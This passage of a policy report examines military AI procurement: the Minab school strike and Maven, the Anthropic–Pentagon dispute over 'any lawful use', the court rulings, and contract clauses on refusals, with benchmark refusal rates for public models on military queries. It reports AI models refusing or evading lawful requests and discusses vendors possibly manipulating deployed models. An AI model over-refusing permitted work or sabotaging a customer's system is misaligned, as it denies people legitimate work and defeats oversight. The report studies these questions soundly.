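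None of these experiments put serving officers in a real targeting cell. Officers know their subject better than online volunteers but work under more pressure, and it is hard to guess which effect is larger. Planting errors in an operational test would measure the net effect on the buyer's own users. Some of those errors should appear in fluent, well-sourced text, as a language model's mistakes often do.

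### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

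The physical evidence also points to an American strike. Experts matched missile fragments to the Tomahawk, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to operate that missile in this conflict. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016.

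American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials told reporters the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven. She also makes a good argument for speed, citing a senior commander who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

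A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average is a poor measure of review time, because many teams can work in parallel and may have done much of the work earlier. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Kaine, 2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. Officers may have spent anywhere from almost no time to hours on the school's entry before the war.

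Press reports agree most closely that the intelligence was outdated. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that information on potential targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but nobody entered them in the database. Kaine's letter cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the site's classification as early as 2019.

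AI's role is more contested. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, adds that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and that Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. In March, however, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a human mistake common in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches a similar conclusion and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

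These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven may have recommended the site because of that entry, and officers may have accepted the recommendation because it came from Maven. The software could have worked as designed throughout. The published accounts of Bloomberg's findings blame reliance on Maven, a platform with many components, and do not establish that the language model Claude had any part in choosing the school. The New York Times described Claude as working with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, not as directly creating targets.

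The companies' statements do not settle the matter either. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dataconomy, citing the BBC, quotes Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, as saying of responsibility in military operations, "That's not our role." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final call. If so, a person approved the strike, but it is still unclear whether that person could have detected the error.

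The Pentagon has released very little. Lawmakers told CNN that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigative report to the command in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

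### Records that would answer the question

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Buyers can set conditions in advance that would help investigators answer such questions.

| Open question about Minab | Purchase condition that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the site, and did a language model contribute? | A log of each recommendation, with the model, version, inputs and output |
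| What evidence did the reviewer have? | Sources and their dates on screen, with a saved copy of what the reviewer saw |
| Who dismissed the warnings, and why? | A log of every alert, with the name of whoever overrode it and the reason |
| Was there time for a real check? | Measured review time per target and the number of targets each person handled |
| Could the reviewer have spotted the error? | Records of operator training and of results on planted errors |

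The log has to name the model because Maven has used more than one. A US government legal brief disclosed that the Pentagon was using xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Amodei's answer suggests that a buyer cannot count on the developer to know how a force used the model, so the government or the integrator has to keep the log.

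The system should record whether the reviewer opened the sources as well as how long the review took, because a file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer takes a phone call. Investigators cannot tell from a log why someone accepted a recommendation, but they could compare how often the same staff accepted correct and incorrect recommendations, which would be decent evidence of overreliance.

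Some of these records may already exist but remain undisclosed, since one of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. A vendor contract cannot force the Pentagon to publish anything, but the program office could require the system to send a copy of its logs to an office outside the operational command, with guaranteed access for investigators. That would matter in a case like this one, where CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them.

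Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent such harm in AI tools and therefore don't get them. Detailed logs are easy to specify before a purchase, but they have drawbacks. They collect sensitive intelligence in one place, and officers who expect an investigator to read their reasons may write them defensively. The program office should refuse delivery of a system that recommends targets if it lacks this logging, though most of it would be excessive for tools that draft letters.

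## Vendor usage policies and the demand for any lawful use

A model's developer often cannot see how a military customer uses the model, but it can still try to restrict that use in written terms. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions in its dealings with the Pentagon. The Pentagon insisted on a term allowing "any lawful use", which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policy prohibits it. Anthropic lost its military business over the dispute, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

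### Policies, contract terms and built-in safeguards

A usage policy is a vendor's published list of what customers may and may not do with its model. It binds customers who have accepted it, and the vendor can rewrite it. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance the next year, according to The Intercept. Vendors can tighten their policies just as easily, so a buyer who relies on a permissive one takes a risk.

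A negotiated contract term binds both parties until they agree to change it, but it doesn't bind anyone else. If a developer sells through an integrator, its agreement is with the integrator, and the government has to follow only the terms in its own contract.

A built-in safeguard is technical. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate program, called a classifier, that screens requests and answers. A safeguard imposes no legal duty, but it affects every user, including those who have never read the policy. It also blocks some permitted requests and misses some forbidden ones.

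Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the public version of Claude has all of these protections. The Pentagon began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024 and moved in March 2025 to Claude Gov, a version for national security work with different safeguards and a looser usage policy. Anthropic had therefore relaxed many of its limits before the dispute began. The looser policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had objected to it before the autumn of 2025.

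### How a vendor's terms enter a government contract

An agency that buys commercial software under the Federal Acquisition Regulation ordinarily accepts the license the vendor offers the public, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The license usually requires customers to follow the vendor's usage policy, so a policy written for civilians can also apply to a military office.

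Federal rules override some license terms automatically. An agency cannot promise to cover a vendor's legal losses without limit, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. Federal law governs disputes, even if the vendor's license specifies a state's law. On GSA's government-wide contracts, a vendor needs the government's consent to make a material change to its terms after the award, so a stricter usage policy published in June would not bind an agency that ordered in March.

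None of these rules cancels a limit on use merely because the government finds it inconvenient. The agency has to negotiate the limit away or add a clause that overrides it. Contracts usually contain an order of precedence, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. If the agency adds an "any lawful use" clause but ranks it below the vendor's license, the limit may still apply.

A vendor has limited power to enforce even a binding usage limit. If the government breaks the limit, the vendor can usually seek money but has little chance of getting a court order to stop the use. Ordinary federal contracts also require the contractor to keep performing during a dispute. That duty does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, so the parties have to specify what happens after a breach, including whether the vendor may suspend service.

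### The dispute with Anthropic

In his Department of War strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The memorandum also says that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". These are orders to officials, so a vendor is bound by the language only if it signs a contract that contains it.

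By then Anthropic was negotiating over the same demand, in talks that had begun in the autumn of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Lin's opinion gives the fullest account of the talks. Anthropic agreed to permit all lawful uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its technical reasons for the exceptions were that Claude might retrieve far more information about people than an analyst intended, and so break privacy laws by accident, and that it was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Anthropic also argued on principle that dropping the limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity".

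Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, that he would respect a decision to choose another vendor and help with an orderly handover. Michael did not dispute this account in court.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

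The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that the contractor ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

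Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied in part on a memo by Michael, who wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could poison its training data or let the model degrade. Michael also cited the company's insistence on limits beyond those set by law, its demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

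The technical part of this case weakened under scrutiny. Anthropic's head of public sector swore that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on a classified network, and Michael did not contradict him in a further declaration. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change the model without the Pentagon's consent, and said an audit was under way to check. The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

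### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". But the company says it kept three limits. As reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, these rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

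At least one of the two descriptions is probably incomplete. The limits add nothing to the lawful-use clause unless they forbid something the law allows, in which case the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of restriction it had just refused from Anthropic. OpenAI bases its confidence partly on "existing laws, regulation and policy", which suggests that the limits depend at least partly on rules the government can change, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

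OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and runs its own safeguards. OpenAI says it can therefore "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, using classifiers it can update. It also promises to keep its own staff involved. It argues that this approach protects better than relying mainly on usage policies, as it says other labs have done.

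That argument has some merit, since a classifier can stop a forbidden request while a policy only prohibits it. But it seems inconsistent with the case against Anthropic. Michael feared a vendor that kept control over a model after delivery, and by the companies' own accounts, OpenAI has more of that control than Anthropic had.

OpenAI's terms changed within days. The Intercept (2026) reported in early March that chief executive Sam Altman had announced additions to make the company's principles "very clear". He said the Department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. This excludes some of the most likely users of surveillance tools, but not the rest of the Department.

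Outsiders can check very little of this because the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the limits are in the signed agreement, and they may well be. But outsiders cannot tell from the section's heading whether OpenAI may read usage logs, report a violation or suspend service, and those rights would largely determine how effective the limits are.

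Even less is public about Google and xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a press report that xAI agreed in February, before Anthropic's deadline, to supply Grok for classified systems. She complains that the Pentagon has disclosed almost nothing about its eight classified-network agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". It is therefore unknown whether Google or xAI kept any limits of their own.

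In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May. She also asked about purchases of bulk data, the use of AI to select Americans for surveillance, and any plan to change the directive on autonomous weapons. The answer about narrower terms would be especially useful to other buyers because it would show whether the Pentagon objects to limits in general or objected only to Anthropic's.

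### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Section 3252 of the defense code, which dates from 2011, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The government had never applied this label to an American company before. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order to the other agencies. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had also given the company no chance to respond and had not explained why milder measures would fail.

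Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier. The same court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products", and the Pentagon could move to other providers if it did so lawfully.

On 27 August Lin made the block on the designation permanent. MeriTalk reported that she found unlawful retaliation and a lack of due process, and that she also ruled for Anthropic on eight other agencies' orders to stop using its products. At a July hearing, government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Lin answered that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model. She again left the Pentagon free to use another vendor.

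The other case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

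The same panel ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority gave these words their neutral dictionary meanings and considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier can pose such a risk without a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the same text and its legislative history that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

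| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| What the Pentagon may do | Stop using Claude and choose another vendor by lawful means | Exclude Claude from its systems, including contractors' work on them |
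| Position in late November | Observers expected the government to fight the ruling, but it is unclear whether it has appealed | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was undecided |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court will agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts makes further review more likely.

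For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude because the designation under the 2018 act still stands. The position was the same after the courts' first rulings in the spring, when MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it for other customers, and that civilian agencies could keep buying it.

The disagreement between the courts matters to any company that sells AI to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those that replaced Claude. If opacity and a disagreement over terms are enough for a supply-risk designation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any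 AI vendor it disagrees with.

### The Pentagon's argument

The case for requiring any lawful use has three steps:

1. Decisions about lawful military action belong to officials who answer to an elected government.
2. A vendor's limit on use can veto such a decision, even in the middle of an operation.
3. Military contracts must therefore permit any lawful use.

Almost nobody disputes that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei himself wrote. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. This lack of accountability is more worrying when there are few suppliers. If three companies made every capable model and all three banned a certain use, they would have set a rule for the armed forces that no legislature had passed.

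The best objection is that an official who signs a contract limiting how a model can be used has also made a decision. Governments routinely buy satellite images, software and data under licenses that restrict their use, without regarding this as a surrender of command. The Pentagon could reply that the official who signs also binds later commanders, who never agreed to the limit and may face an unforeseen crisis. That is a good reason to keep contracts short and easy to exit, but a weaker reason to refuse every limit.

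The claim about a veto is partly factual, and the Pentagon's evidence for it is mixed. A vendor can veto an operation only if it can stop the model or frighten officials out of using it. Anthropic could not stop the model, and its lawyer told the court that the company could not see how the military was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

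Michael's account of the December meeting is the best evidence on the other side. If a base were under attack by more drones than its operators could handle one at a time, the commander might want to let the system choose which to shoot down. A contract that required the commander to call Anthropic first would be absurd. Lin notes that Anthropic proposed language disclaiming any say over operations, so it is uncertain whether the company would have insisted on the call. A careful buyer would settle this in the contract, which could let a senior officer make an exception immediately and report it afterwards. The vendor could end the relationship later but could not interrupt the defense of the base.

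With such a clause, the first two steps no longer lead to the third. They establish that no vendor should be able to halt an operation, a much narrower requirement than permitting any lawful use. Hegseth's directive also reduces the discretion of the officials it is meant to protect, because a program office may not accept even one harmless limit to get the best model for its task.

The Pentagon's fear also came partly from relying on a single model on its classified networks. If a second working model were available there, a vendor's refusal would be only an inconvenience.

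### The vendors' argument

The companies that want limits argue along these lines:

1. A model's maker knows where the model is unreliable.
2. The law is unsettled on some uses, so a lawful use may still be dangerous or wrong.
3. Specific limits therefore belong in the contract.

The maker knows a great deal that the buyer does not, because it has watched the model fail in training and in tests for many customers. But it knows little about the mission, since it has not seen the classified data, the tactics or the commander's other checks. An army might compare the model with a truck. The manufacturer states a maximum load, but the army may exceed it in an emergency, and nobody expects the manufacturer to have a say. On this view, a vendor must warn its customer, but the customer decides how to use the model.

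The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A truck's maximum load is a tested figure, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a language model will pick the wrong person as a target. An overloaded truck also mainly endangers its crew, while a person wrongly targeted usually had no part in the decision. And the Pentagon can waive most of its own test rules, so a vendor has some reason to doubt that anyone will act on a warning.

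A limit based on a model's unreliability should end when the model becomes reliable. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job safely. The contract could therefore specify what test a later version must pass to end the limit, and who would run it. This would also expose a vendor that gave a technical excuse for a moral objection.

Unreliability is a much weaker explanation for the ban on mass surveillance. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a danger that a more accurate model would increase. The ban therefore has to be justified by the claim that the law doesn't prohibit all mass surveillance.

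The obvious objection is that Congress and the courts should fill the gaps, because a company has no more right to do so than the Pentagon does. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, the limit should not hinder the Pentagon. But signing it would still give the vendor a say in what counts as mass surveillance, and the two sides might disagree about, for example, screening the phone records of 50,000 contractors.

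A vendor can answer that declining to sell a service changes no law. The government can still buy from someone else, do the work itself or ask Congress for clearer authority. This answer seems right as long as the vendor can refuse without being punished, so the court cases bear directly on the argument. As Henderson observed in her dissent, the majority's reading treats a contractor as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

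That reading could hurt the Pentagon as a buyer. It needs vendors to admit where their models are weak, which they often do by advising against a particular use. A company that saw how Anthropic was treated may decide to accept every use and keep its doubts to itself. The majority could respond that a company can voice doubts without writing them into a contract, but in his memo Michael also faulted Anthropic for its public criticism and its questions about an operation.

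Vendors have a strong case for limits that concern reliability, if the limits are specific and can be lifted when a model passes a test. Their case is weaker for limits that rest on political principle. Those would have more legitimacy and last longer if Congress made them law. Until it does, though, a contract may be the only binding rule available.

### Bulk data, unsafe uses and limits nobody can check

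Data brokers sell records of where phones have been and what their owners have looked at online. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's phone locations from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets of Americans' personal information. Analysts could once read only a small part of such a dataset, but a language model could read all of it and write a profile of every person included.

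Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether to allow this. Anthropic's limit would probably forbid it, although "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition. OpenAI's limit is worded similarly, and the company treats laws that restrict domestic surveillance by the military as a safeguard. Those laws offer the least protection in this case because the purchase may be legal.

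All of these terms are flawed because they depend on how a use is labeled. An Army unit might search purchased location data to find out whether soldiers' phones are giving away a secret base. Few people would object, even though the search involves bulk data on Americans. Another unit might use the same data to list everyone who attended a protest. A useful term would describe the operation, for instance by barring the system from building or ranking profiles of people in the United States from purchased data without a court order. This would allow the Army's search if it reported only places, but would prohibit the list of protesters. False positives are another reason for caution. A model that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false suspects in a dataset covering ten million people.

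Autonomous weapons are the clearest example of a lawful use that a vendor may think unsafe. No American law prohibits them, as Warren points out, and Pentagon policy allows them after senior review. The Navy might want a model to choose which ships its drones target when jamming cuts them off from their operators, and the vendor's tests might show that the model mistakes one civilian ship in 50 for a warship. If the contract permits any lawful use and sets no further conditions, the Navy can go ahead, and the officer who approves the plan may never hear of the vendor's result. A flat ban on autonomous weapons would prevent even a trial on a test range.

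A better contract would require the vendor to disclose the result and let the Navy test the system without live weapons. It would ban operational use until the system met a stated error limit in the Navy's own tests, unless a named senior official overrode the ban in writing. The government would then keep its authority, and the official could not later claim ignorance. The vendor might still refuse to take part. Hegseth's mention of the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to compel it, but engineers forced to work on a use they consider reckless can't be relied on to report test results candidly.

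Usage limits are hardest to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude there, so its limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to obey them. OpenAI's classifiers may do better, but they examine only text, not how the military uses the output. A request to sort 5,000 phone numbers by their movements looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign fighters or to Americans. OpenAI staff working on the network could learn more from the surrounding work, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public, and perhaps their own managers, what they found.

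Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the program has to check whether it follows the vendor's usage limits. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine a random sample of logged uses each quarter and report the number of violations to the armed services and intelligence committees. The vendor would need only that number, not details of the missions. Even an unchecked limit has some value, because it gives a military lawyer grounds to object and a whistleblower a written promise to cite. But a program office that relies on an unchecked limit should record it as a promise rather than a control.

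## Refusals, truthfulness and neutrality as contract requirements

A buyer can check a promise about how a model behaves more easily than one about how an armed force uses it, because checking behavior requires only the model and a set of requests. An armed force might reasonably want a model that rarely refuses lawful requests, indicates when its answers are uncertain and does not slant them. American officials have pursued all three aims since 2025, but mostly in terms that cannot be tested.

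### What makes a clause testable

A clause on model behavior is testable if two honest testers would reach the same verdict. The clause must specify a set of requests, a rule for scoring the replies, a threshold, and a remedy if the model fails to meet it.

The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is meaningless unless evaluators know which requests it should decline. A model should help plan a lawful ambush, but it should refuse to write a radio message in which troops pose as a Red Cross team to lure the enemy into that ambush, because the law of war forbids killing by such deceit. A model can also evade a request, for example by answering a question about how to clear a building with advice to follow unit procedures. Evasion can be worse than refusal because a hurried user may not notice that the answer is missing.

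A clause for an invented planning assistant might look like this:

| Part | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Requests | 600 lawful requests from the staff's own work and 300 unlawful ones written by military lawyers, all withheld from the vendor |
| Scoring rule | Two people mark each reply as an answer, a refusal, an evasion, a statement that the model lacks the information, or a blank; a third settles disagreements |
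| Threshold | The model refuses, evades or leaves blank no more than 3 percent of the lawful requests, and refuses at least 98 percent of the unlawful ones |
| Remedy | The vendor has 30 days to fix a failure, after which the buyer may reject the version or end the contract without penalty |

The scoring rule separates "I don't know" from refusal because a clause that penalized both would reward guessing. Blank replies also need their own category because they usually come from a filter around the model, which the vendor can change more easily than the model itself.

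### How often models refuse military requests

The highest published figures come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries that they considered legitimate and common but likely to make a model refuse. The team put them to 31 public models. These are some of the results:

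| Model | Answered | Evaded | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 0% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 95.2% |

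All twenty team members work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if buyers decide that general-purpose ones refuse too much. The queries are private, although the company offers to let American service members and civil servants audit them. However, the team also reported results unfavorable to EdgeRunner. One of its military models refused 96.7 percent of the queries, and another answered slightly fewer than DeepSeek R1 did.

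The scoring probably undercounts evasion. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model classified only the replies that contained one, so an evasion without such a phrase counted as an answer. The team had tried having the second model judge every reply, but the violent content triggered that model's own safeguards, and it marked many full answers as refusals. A buyer who automates the scoring should have people check a sample.

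The choice of requests matters even more than the scoring. FitzGerald and colleagues also built a set of 1,047 queries with an AI model. Command R+ answered 56.7 percent of these, compared with 17.5 percent of the veterans' queries, while Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off answered 13.9 percent, compared with 58.1 percent. Many of the machine-written queries were unanswerable, such as one about the defenses of an unnamed "carrier".

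On the ARMOR benchmark of military law, by contrast, no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. Johns and colleagues, partly funded by the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, had reviewed the questions to keep out violence that might trigger a filter. A few models still refused some questions over terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR but the lowest of the public models on the veterans' queries.

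In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found refusal rates between these extremes. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names removed. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 percent. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable. A force operating in the Middle East could therefore meet far more refusals than one using the same model in Eastern Europe.

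Li and colleagues also scored how often the models' recommendations complied with the law of war. Claude complied in 92.0 percent of cases and Gemini, which refused more often, in 85.0 percent. Among the leading models, the refusal rate is a poor predictor of lawful behavior. But the three smallest models refused least, at 1.5 percent or lower, and complied least, at 31.0 to 38.5 percent, so the team goes too far in concluding that refusing and complying are "completely decoupled".

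None of these studies estimates how often a model would refuse an ordinary day's requests at a headquarters. They also tested public models, not government versions such as Claude Gov. An office running a pilot could draw several hundred requests at random from the pilot's logs, have a lawyer remove any unlawful ones, and measure how often the model refuses the rest.

### The disputed OpenAI clause

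The Pentagon appears to have wanted a contract term on refusals without this detail. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003, which was released in the Intercept's lawsuit. OpenAI's deliverables included "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

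OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the Department had agreed to remove it.

The government changed its account of the document. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested it might be a draft but could not explain why the government had released it. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson added that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

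The denials may well be true, since drafts and final contracts often share a number. Only the executed text would confirm this, and neither side had produced it when the article appeared in September. OpenAI's 27 February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its contents. Still, OpenAI says the draft's language came from the Department, so the draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

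Heidy Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also have a more innocent meaning. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military planner can have a lawful reason to ask for that. A reader can't tell from the drafting which meaning the Pentagon intended. It specifies no set of requests and no figure for "minimal", and a model that helped with every unlawful order would satisfy it.

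GSA drafted a similar requirement for its government-wide contracts. Under the draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). GSA later removed a provision that would have required outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). It issued the clause around the end of September (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026).

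### Why a buyer needs two refusal rates

A vendor that makes a model less suspicious of requests in general will usually get fewer refusals of both lawful and unlawful ones. Suppose a planning assistant receives 10,000 requests a week, of which 20 are unlawful, and the vendor offers three versions:

| | Cautious version | Permissive version | Discriminating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful requests refused | 15% (1,497) | 2% (200) | 3% (299) |
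| Unlawful requests refused | 95% (19) | 60% (12) | 95% (19) |
| Unlawful requests answered | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Overall refusal rate | 15.2% | 2.1% | 3.2% |

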